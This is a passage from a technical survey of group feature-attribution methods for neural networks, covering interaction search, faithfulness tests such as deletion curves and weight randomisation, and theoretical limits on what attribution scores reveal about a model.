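Running a large model tens of thousands of times for one explanation takes too much computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by assuming that interactions form a hierarchy. If three words have a large joint term, for example, the single words and some of the pairs probably have large terms too. They ran SPEX on 20 inputs from each of two tasks until it predicted the output well, then examined the largest terms. On average, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one feature from a large term were also among the largest terms.

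Decision trees are good at learning such hierarchies, because a tree that has already split on one word can split on a second word further down the branch. ProxySPEX uses them as follows:

1. Hide random sets of features and run the network on each masked input.
2. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the network's output from the list of features present. This ensemble is the proxy.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms, which a known algorithm can do exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.
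4. If it improves the predictions on held-out masks, fit the sizes of those terms again using the network's outputs.

ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to produce an equally good explanation. The speedup was smaller because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast for DistilBERT and about five times as fast for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

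The tests covered 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, and 50 captioned photographs with 60 to 85 features (image patches and caption words). The number of runs was 2 to 8 times n log₂ n for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for an input with 100 features. Across the datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model without interactions. These were few runs for SPEX, which was competitive with the linear model only at the larger numbers of runs. The main text names two language models with 8 billion parameters and the appendix names one with 3 billion, so it is unclear which model answered the questions.

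Trees can miss an interaction that has no smaller terms beneath it. For example, an alarm might sound when exactly one of two door sensors reads "open". Neither sensor has any effect when averaged over the other's readings, so splitting on either one first does not improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation, where trees performed poorly on ten interactions of five features each with no smaller terms.

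### A successor from 2026

The terms that ProxySPEX finds describe the trees, and they describe the network only as far as the trees imitate it. Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, adds a correction for the difference:

interaction in the network = interaction in the trees + interaction in (network − trees)

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly and estimates the second from the same masked inputs. It also extracts interactions directly from the trees. ProxySPEX's extraction time can grow exponentially with tree depth, so it has to limit how deep the trees are.

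Thies and colleagues report lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. But the correction can also make estimates less accurate. For interactions of up to k features among n, their bound on the correction's variance grows with n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. With 100 features, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, so it suits an analysis of a few groups better than one of a few hundred words.

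### Do only a few interactions matter?

All of these searches need the important interactions to be few or to follow a simple pattern. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if there are too many large terms. Evidence from language models gives the assumption some support. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which uses interactions to study how further training changes a model, found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero and only a small fraction were relatively large.

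SPEX's own results are more mixed. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it recovered an average of 82 terms, fewer than one for every ten words. These terms accounted for 71% of the variation in the output. The other 29% could come from many small interactions or a few large ones that SPEX missed. For DROP, SPEX left between a third and a half of the variation unexplained.

Redundant features cause a different difficulty. Suppose ten sentences in a document state the same fact, and a model answers correctly if at least one is visible. Every nonempty set of these sentences then has a dividend of 1 or −1, so one simple rule produces 1,023 nonzero dividends. The Fourier terms for these sets are tiny, because a random mask that hides each sentence half of the time hides all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average. An explanation could therefore predict the output for almost every random mask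 while omitting the fact the answer depends on. If the analyst treats the ten sentences as one group, the 1,023 dividends become a single dividend of 1, and half of the random masks hide the whole group, which reveals its effect.

Grouping also makes the results easier to read. Kang and colleagues note that reviewing a list of interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues find interactions harder to interpret than single scores. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five levels of evidence for judging such methods, and they list SPEX, which Yu co-authored, among the methods that have difficulty reaching some of those levels.

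## Testing whether the scores describe the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, regardless of how plausible it looks to a person. Nobody knows the correct scores for a typical deep network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They remove the features with the highest scores, retrain or scramble the network, or plant a rule in the training data and check whether the explanation shows it.

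### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. A faster fall is a better result. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a network scores a photograph 0.90 for "heron", and the top group is the bird, which covers 20% of the picture. The analyst blurs the bird in four steps, then does the same to 20 random regions of equal size:

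| Share of picture removed | Bird | Random regions (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 15% | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Average of the curve | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Removing the bird lowers the output by 0.70, while removing a random region of the same size lowers it by 0.18 on average. Part of that 0.18 may be missingness bias, and part may come from random regions that overlap the bird. The analyst should also compare the bird with each of the 20 random regions. If removing the bird causes the largest drop, the chance that a randomly chosen region would do the same is only 1 in 21. The random regions should be as compact as the bird, because scattered patches would add more artificial edges.

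An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores features in order of score, highest first, so a faster rise in the output is better. For text, researchers often measure the output at a single cutoff instead of drawing a curve. Sarpong and Commey describe the two usual measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top features, which should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain, which should be small. For the heron, comprehensiveness is 0.70, and if the output for the bird alone is 0.75, sufficiency is 0.15.

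The two measures can conflict when features are redundant. Each of the two door sensors from the first section gets 0 on both, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency.

Deletion scores also depend on how many features the model uses. You and colleagues note that they favour models that rely on only a few, however faithful the explanation is. Here are three invented models with ten groups each. In every case the explanation ranks the groups correctly, and the tester removes or restores one group at a time:

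| Model | Deletion average (lower is better) | Insertion average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One group decides the output | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Each group adds 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any one group is enough | 0.91 | 0.91 |

So deletion scores can help compare explanations of the same model, but they are poor for comparing explanations of different models. The networks that You and colleagues built, which add up predictions from several groups of features, had the best insertion scores on all three tasks. They also had the best deletion score on ImageNet, but some competing methods had better deletion scores on the other two tasks.

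These tests use only the ranking of the features. Infidelity, a measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, also tests the sizes of the scores. For groups, it can take this form:

infidelity = average of (sum of the removed groups' scores − actual drop in output)²

In the X-ray example, removing one group at a time gives the Shapley values an infidelity of 0.0028. The removal scores get a perfect 0, because they are defined as the drops these removals cause. Removing two groups at a time gives 0.0061 for the Shapley values and 0.0067 for the removal scores. The better method therefore depends on which removals the tester chooses.

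### The same output by a different route

A network may give the right answer for a masked image by using internal features that it didn't use for the original. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To show that it can happen, they built a method that searches directly for the masks with the highest insertion scores. They tested it on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network, and checked the internal features as follows:

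1. In a late layer of the network, find the channels (internal feature detectors) that support the prediction for the original image. Switch off the one whose loss lowers the predicted probability most, then the next, until the probability has fallen by half.
2. Keep those channels off and repeat the insertion test.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

If the masked images use the same channels as the original, much of the insertion score should disappear. These are the results for VGG16, a standard image network:

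| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Share of insertion score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search for the best masks | 0.729 | 0.185 | 79% |
| The same search with a constraint | 0.512 | 0.117 | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 39% |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 36% |

The direct search had by far the highest insertion score, but most of that score didn't depend on the channels behind the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels instead left about 99.5% of the score for every method, so the losses from switching off the original channels weren't just a result of damaging the network.

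Zhang and McMillan also ran the search on completely black images. For 94.7% of the requested categories, it found a mask that made VGG16 predict that category. A black image contains no evidence for any category, so the mask must have created the pattern that the network recognised. The constrained search blocks changes that would move the network's internal activity further from its values for the original image. It succeeded with only 0.1% of the black images.

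In the channel test, the direct search, which was designed to exploit the insertion test, kept far more of its score than any of the existing methods tested. The result is therefore mainly a warning against choosing or training explanation methods by their insertion scores alone. A deletion test would have helped reveal the problem, since the direct search had the worst deletion score of all the methods on ImageNet.

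The channel test also has limits. Any masking changes the network's internal activity, and Zhang and McMillan give no threshold for how much change makes an explanation wrong. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that hid image patches did not distinguish the direct search (0.453) from two existing methods (0.467 and 0.462). All their experiments used image classification.

### Retraining after removal

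Retraining reduces missingness bias by making masked inputs part of the training data. In the remove-and-retrain test, which Sarpong and Commey attribute to Hooker and colleagues, the tester masks the top-ranked features in every example, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. The tester also trains a second network with the same number of random features masked. If the first network is less accurate than the second, the top-ranked features carried information that it couldn't easily get from the remaining features.

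A small fall doesn't show that the explanation was wrong, because the new network may rely on a near-copy of the missing features, as in Au and colleagues' experiment. The test also takes at least one full training run for each number of features removed.

The shape of the mask can also reveal a photograph's category. In one experiment, You and colleagues trained a network to guess the category of ImageNet photographs from the masks alone. With masks from one gradient-based method, the network was right 13.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. A network retrained on masked photographs could use the same clue, which would make the removed features seem less important than they were.

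### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should differ from those of the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test popular ways of drawing heatmaps. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image network, in 17 stages from the output layer down. After each stage, they compared the new heatmaps with the originals. They also tested smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

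In a separate test, researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network had learned no real connection between images and labels, so its explanations should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two failing methods hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

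The result for integrated gradients was mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of the absolute scores stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists integrated gradients as passing both tests, which leaves out the result for absolute scores. Adding up signed scores within each region may be less affected by this problem than mapping absolute values, but Adebayo and colleagues didn't test group scores.

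*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) challenged this kind of test. According to the summary in *Playing the network backward* (2026), some structure from the input and the scale of the network's internal activity survive the randomisation, which can keep the similarity deceptively high. If so, a high similarity doesn't prove that a method ignores what the network has learned.

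The test result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the cosine similarity between the network's built-in heatmaps before and after randomisation was 0.963, which suggests little change, but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a method whose heatmaps were almost unchanged on two measures (about 0.99 and 1.00) but clearly different on a third (about 0.45 to 0.56). For group scores, comparing the order of the groups makes sense because most readers will use that order.

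Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. A method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass too.

### Planting a rule

A tester who plants a rule in the training data knows at least part of the correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a test of this kind that Bastings and colleagues developed for text. The tester adds a shortcut to the training data, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the explanation ranks the shortcut near the top.

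A tester could add the word "zeta" to every positive film review in the training set. If adding "zeta" to a negative review then makes the trained model's prediction positive, the model has learned to use the word as a shortcut, and "zeta" should get a high positive score. The tester needs to confirm this before judging the score, because a low score would be correct if the model had ignored the word.

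Passing this test shows that the method can find this kind of rule in this kind of model. But an unusual word is easy to detect, so finding it is little evidence that the method can also find shortcuts spread across a whole document. For group attributions, the tester should also plant a rule that crosses groups, such as one in which "zeta" counts only if another sentence contains "omega". This would show how the chosen partition affects the attribution of a joint effect.

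### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured whether two methods picked the same top features, whether the ranks and signs of those features matched, and whether the methods ranked a chosen set of features in a similar order.

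They applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to models for four datasets. The results varied widely:

- For a neural network that predicted criminal risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
- For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
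- For images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored superpixels. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels.

The image comparison used different methods for the two feature sizes, so it doesn't establish that grouping makes methods agree. LIME and SHAP both work by masking random sets of superpixels, so they might have agreed better than the gradient methods regardless of feature size. Krishna and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about how they resolve disagreements between methods. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

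In response, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training networks so that different methods agree about them. This makes the methods' answers more consistent, but they could still agree on a wrong answer. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to differences in how methods mask features and how they divide the credit for interactions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, points out that changing a single method's settings can also change its results.

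Many disagreements between explanation methods arise because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, reference and value function. The analyst should then estimate each method's sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement about the model.

Explanations can also differ because the models do. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with the same predictive behaviour could have very different attributions, especially when one was made of decision trees and the other was linear. Both explanations can be correct. For example, one model might use only the first door sensor and another only the second. Their predictions would always match, but correct explanations would credit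 different sensors.

### Agreement without accuracy

A test on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, shows that agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that they are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few of these are active at a time, and many are easier for people to interpret.

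They trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score the features. They then changed 116 of the features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how far each change shifted the model toward "wonderful" or "awful" as the next word.

The sizes of the SHAP scores correlated weakly but significantly with the sizes of the measured effects, at 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. The scores did not reliably agree with the direction of the effects (−0.054 and −0.157, neither significant). Yet for the neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.

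SHAP may have described the classifiers accurately despite the low correlations. Its scores explain classifiers that were right about 75% of the time, whereas the measured effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. A feature could help a classifier recognise a good review without making GPT-2 more likely to produce the word "wonderful". The low correlations are better evidence against using such scores to predict what will happen inside the language model than against SHAP's description of the classifiers.

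Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the methods ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing.

### A minimum set of checks

No single metric is enough. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that did best on one faithfulness metric often did worst on another. Their own checklist for attribution studies has ten items. Seven describe the calculation, two call for tests of the result, and the last covers known weaknesses. For a group attribution, a reasonable minimum would be:

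1. Record the model, the output (such as a probability or log-odds), the groups, the reference input, the value function and the scoring method. If the method samples at random, give the number of samples and the random seed. Also state whether any heatmap shows signed or absolute scores.
2. Repeat the calculation with new random seeds, another reference and another partition, and with slightly altered inputs. Large changes are a warning, but stability alone proves little, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable.
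3. Remove the top group, then keep it alone. Do the same with at least 20 random groups of equal size and similar shape, and report the whole range of their results.
4. Randomise the network's weights and compute the scores again. Compare the order of the groups over many inputs, because a few groups can easily end up in the same order by chance.
5. If retraining is affordable, plant a rule that resembles the suspected fault. Confirm that the new model uses it before checking whether the explanation finds it.
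6. Report any failed checks and known weaknesses that apply to the case, such as the use of interventional scores for strongly correlated groups.

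## What the scores cannot show about a model's reasoning

An analyst can compute a group's score correctly and still be unable to answer someone's question about it. A customer who learns that her credit record lowered her chance of a loan will probably want to know what would happen if she improved it a little. The score for her credit record instead compares it with a reference, which may be far from her situation.

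### Two models with the same score

Take two models with a single input z, which is 1 in the case to explain and 0 in the reference:

f(z) = z

g(z) = 3z − 2z²

Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. Only one feature can receive the credit, so every complete method gives it a score of 1 in both models. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the slope of g, which is 3 − 4z, between 0 and 1, and the average is 1. But the models respond in opposite ways to a small change in z:

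| z | f(z) | g(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

The output of g peaks at z = 0.75 and is falling when z reaches 1. The score depends only on the outputs at z = 0 and z = 1, so the peak does not affect it.

The same can happen with a group of features. Suppose z is the brightness of an image region, where 0 is black and 1 is the original photograph. Dimming the region by a tenth lowers the output of f and raises the output of g, although the region has a score of 1 for both functions.

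### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. They framed it as a hypothesis test in which an analyst must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near an input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature". The analyst knows the input, the reference and the type of model, but learns about the particular model only through its scores. The analyst may use any rule, including a randomized one, to decide from the scores.

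They judge each rule by its worst case. If "rising" is the default answer, specificity is the rule's lowest chance of a correct verdict among all the rising models, and sensitivity is its lowest chance among all the falling ones. An analyst who ignores the scores and answers "rising" 70% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that for any complete and linear attribution method,

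specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

"Linear" here describes the attribution method, not the model, which can be nonlinear. If a model adds up separate functions of its features, a linear method gives each feature a score that depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties. So do Shapley and Owen values if the analyst uses a fixed reference or the interventional value function. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but did not prove one.

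The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- **Some of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood.** If the question is about changes of up to 10%, at least some reference values must be further away than that. When the reference is the training data, a single such example is enough.
- **The class of models is rich enough.** It must include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Moderately large networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, meet this condition.

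The proof keeps any chosen behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function's slope further away, which changes the output at the reference and therefore the score. With the right slope, the score can take any value. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score, as f and g do. Suppose a rule answers "falling" with probability p whenever the score is 1. It is right about g with probability p and right about f with probability 1 − p, so its specificity and sensitivity cannot total more than 1.

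Bilodeau and colleagues extend the proof to groups of features. The proof uses models that are sums of single-feature functions. For these models, grouping the features before scoring gives the same totals as adding up their scores afterwards, so neither method avoids the problem.

The theorem limits what an analyst can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. The two properties are compatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both. As a worst-case result, the theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that training often produces them.

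The paper also considers models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and concludes that the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of them. The proof assumes that the reference values average 0, but the stated result omits this condition. With n = 2, an input of 1, and references of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of the models. With 0.8 as the only reference, the figure is about 2%. The score can therefore be a much better guide to the slope when the reference is close to the input.

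### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of eight datasets to see whether ordinary networks cause the same trouble. Five of the datasets were tables covering wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone. The other three were collections of handwritten digits, clothing images and small colour photographs.

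They took 20 test examples for each network and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. This gave them the correct answers to two questions:

- **Recourse:** is the average output higher when the feature increases than when it decreases?
- **Spurious features:** does changing the feature make the output vary unusually widely, compared with the same kind of change in 100 other examples?

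They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution scores, using 40 cut-offs. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The image results have limited relevance to group scores because each feature was a single pixel, and one pixel rarely matters much. The recourse test also puts SHAP and integrated gradients at a disadvantage. It treats a high score as a sign that increasing the feature will increase the output. But in a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the reference:

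score = w × (x − x′)

When the reference is the average, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income, even if a higher income always helps. If the feature values are spread evenly around the average, this test would do no better than guessing on a linear model, even though dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and its average would recover the coefficient exactly. This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the reference set every feature to its minimum instead of its mean, since no feature can be below its minimum.

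The test for spurious features uses only the size of the score, so it avoids the problem with signs. Its poor results are therefore better evidence against the scores, although a feature close to its reference value gets a small score in a linear model even if the model responds strongly to it.

### What the theorem leaves standing

In a linear model, the formula above converts a score into a coefficient, which gives the effect of a change of any size. For other models, the gradient describes how the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can distinguish, without error, models that are sensitive to such a change in a feature from models that are not. Finding the effect of larger changes requires running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

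Scores are also still useful for questions about the difference from the reference. In the example with f and g, the score of 1 is the correct increase in output when z moves from 0 to 1. With several groups, removal scores give such differences exactly. An exactly computed, nonzero interventional Shapley value shows that the output depends on the group for at least some inputs, because a group that never affects the output scores 0.

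A Shapley value near zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, since positive and negative effects can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

Scores can be more informative if the analyst already knows that the model is simple. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions the model could be, given its type and its output for one input. They call an explanation informative if the functions it doesn't rule out form a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels.

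A linear function's output and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. This no longer holds if the function can also have tiny ripples, as in x + 0.001 sin(5000x). This function never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from −4 to 6, so its gradient at a single point depends mostly on the ripple. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for linear functions and uninformative for functions with ripples of this kind. Similarly, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if it is known to be a shallow one.

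They conclude that a developer who supplies explanations should also disclose how simple or robust the model is, or show that each explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They call current explanations of single predictions meaningless unless the developer does one of these. That is too strong for narrow enough questions. The gradient of the rippled function is uninformative by their definition, which concerns the function as a whole, but it still gives the correct direction for a small enough change.

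### Do the scores have to add up?

The theorem depends partly on completeness. Suppose an alarm outputs 1 when the temperature is above 0°C and 0 otherwise. The temperature is 20°C and the reference is −10°C. Changing the temperature by a degree has no effect on the output, so a score that described behaviour near the input would be 0, but a complete score must be 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses a similar step function to prove that completeness is incompatible with giving 0 to every feature that has no effect near the input.

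They regard the usual axioms as too restrictive. Their main argument concerns methods that are complete and linear and give 0 to features that never affect the output. They show that if the model is smooth, the scores of any such method are close to the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from the reference. The gap depends on the model's curvature and is zero for a linear model. But g has a gradient of −1 at the input, so the product is −1, while its complete score is +1. The result is therefore of little use for strongly curved models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend it to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners where the slope jumps. However, the curvature at a corner grows without limit as the smoothing decreases, so their bound stops being useful.

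Their alternative builds the scores from very simple models:

1. Take a model that outputs 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it. Decide how much credit each feature should get for such a model.
2. Approximate the real model with a grid of small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there.
3. Add up the scores for the boxes, and let the boxes shrink.

With two features that range from 0 to 1, one choice in the first step leads to

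score of x₁ = average of f(x₁, y) over all y from 0 to 1

This is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature takes every possible value. Other choices give other existing measures, including the conditional average. In this framework, choosing an attribution method means choosing how much weight to give each part of the input space.

The new scores have their own problems, such as giving credit to a feature that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and both are 1. The formula gives 1 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂. Subtracting the model's average output of 1/2 from both scores fixes this, and the framework allows it. For the model x₁x₂, the same correction gives each feature 1/4. The output is 3/4 above its average of 1/4, but the two scores add up to only 1/2. The remaining 1/4 is the interaction, which belongs to neither feature. A complete method would have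 to divide it between them.

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to methods that give up completeness, but giving it up doesn't make the scores informative about small changes. When a model has only one feature, there is nothing to average over, so the uncorrected score is just the output, which is again 1 for both f and g.

### Different algorithms, same scores

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires an attribution method to give such networks the same scores, a property called implementation invariance. The paper requires this because training can produce different weights for the same function, and the credit for an output shouldn't depend on which weights it produces.

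If two networks compute the same function with different algorithms, they must get the same scores, so the scores can't reveal which algorithm either network uses. For example, one network might multiply one-digit numbers by repeated addition, while another has memorised all 100 answers. If their outputs always match, their Shapley values will too, because the calculation uses only outputs.

Two networks might agree on every realistic input and differ on masked ones. Their scores could then differ too, but the difference would reflect how the networks respond to masking and would not identify the algorithms they use.

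The paper gives a small example of two equivalent networks, here called A and B:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Network A subtracts 1 after applying the first ReLU and network B subtracts it before, but their outputs are always equal. With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a reference of 0 for both inputs, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the layers, gives the same scores for A but 2 and −1 for B.

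DeepLIFT's scores contain some information about the network's internal structure, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* mentions as a possible effect of breaking implementation invariance. But nobody could work out from the scores 2 and −1 where the network subtracts 1. A method that breaks implementation invariance can therefore produce scores that depend on the network's algorithm but don't explain it.

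To help tell the two networks apart, an investigator could look inside them for a running total, which only the network that adds repeatedly would have, not the one that memorised its answers. When the adding network multiplies 3 by 7, the total should go from 7 to 14 to 21. Finding those numbers would not be enough, because a network can store a number without using it. The investigator would also need to change the total partway through, for example from 14 to 15, and see whether the answer rises from 21 to 22.

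This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Zhang and McMillan's test, which switched off internal channels, is a simple example. The test requires access to the network's internals and a specific hypothesis about what they do. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that integrated gradients does not address "the logic employed by the network".

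### Influence on the model and causes in the world

Cropping the scanner's marking out of the X-ray would lower the predicted probability of pneumonia, but it would not affect the patient's health. The score measures how much the marking influences the model. Sarpong and Commey identify confusion between attribution and causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

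The scores can also miss how an action in the world would change a prediction. In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of heart disease from a patient's pulse and ignores weekly exercise, although exercise is one of its inputs. Each extra beat per minute adds 0.01 to the predicted risk, and five more hours of exercise a week would lower the patient's pulse by 10 beats per minute. The interventional score for exercise is 0 because the model doesn't use it. But if the patient takes up the extra exercise, their lower pulse will reduce the predicted risk by 0.10.

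A drug that slowed the pulse by 10 beats would lower the model's prediction by just as much, even if it did nothing to prevent heart disease. Finding out whether the actual risk would fall takes medical evidence, such as a clinical trial.

To predict how exercise affects the model's output, we need to know how the inputs affect one another. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds this knowledge through a causal graph (a diagram of which features influence which) and functions that describe those influences. The graph comes from outside the network, so two analysts who use different graphs for the same network can get different scores. The method is designed to work this way, and its causal conclusions are only as reliable as the graph.

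### Equally accurate models can use different groups

Data often contain more than one way to predict the right answer. Suppose that either the lungs alone or the scanner's marking alone would be enough to classify 90% of a hospital's X-rays correctly. One network might learn to use the lungs and another the marking. They would be equally accurate at that hospital, but the second would fail at a hospital whose scanners don't print a marking. An attribution for one network would not show what the other uses.

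When two features are copies of each other, like the door sensors, even the individual predictions can be identical. If x₁ always equals x₂, then all of the following models produce the same output on real data. The scores are for an input of (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0):

| Model | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5x₁ − 3x₂ | 5 | −3 | 2 |

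When features are strongly correlated, several models may fit the data equally well, so the one that training produces may depend on the random numbers used. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to a single model, stable when someone retrains it, and free of ties. The paper's experiments cover 11 datasets, but they use models made of decision trees rather than deep networks.

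Suppose two features are nearly identical, and retraining favours each half of the time. A ranking that always puts the same one first will be wrong for half of the models, while a ranking that follows each model will keep changing. The paper recommends combining many trained models and treating the two features as tied. This gives a stable description of what models trained on the data tend to use, but it may not describe the particular model a bank or hospital uses.

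Putting the near-copies in the same group also makes the result more stable. The last column of the table is the same for every model. Combining groups doesn't help with the lungs and the marking, because an analyst needs separate scores for them to detect the shortcut. The hospital would have to repeat the attribution each time it retrained the network.

### Which conclusions follow

Günther and colleagues note that a model's builder can also manipulate the scores. The table below assumes an honest builder and scores without sampling error, so an outside auditor has to be more cautious than the table suggests.

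| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the change from the reference | The scores account for the whole change | Each score is the effect of changing that group alone |
| Income has a positive Shapley value | Income gets credit for raising this prediction above its reference level | A slightly higher income would raise the prediction |
| A group has a removal score of 0 | Returning the group to its reference values, with the others unchanged, leaves the output the same | The model ignores the group |
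| A group has a nonzero interventional Shapley value | The output depends on the group for at least some inputs | The output responds to small changes near this input |
| A feature has a positive gradient | A small enough increase raises the output | A large increase raises the output |
| A feature in a linear model has a score of 6 and is 2 above its reference | Its coefficient is 3 | Dividing the score by the distance also works for a deep network |
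| Two networks have identical scores for an input | The method divides the credit for that input in the same way | The networks use the same algorithm |
| The scanner's marking has a high interventional score | The network's predictions depend on the marking | The marking causes pneumonia |
| The lungs have a high interventional score in one network | That network's predictions depend on the lungs | An equally accurate network also uses the lungs |

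## Finding a model's faults with group attributions

A high score for the scanner's marking doesn't prove that the pneumonia network has a fault, but it gives the hospital something specific to test. Its engineers can paste the marking onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change. A full investigation has seven steps:

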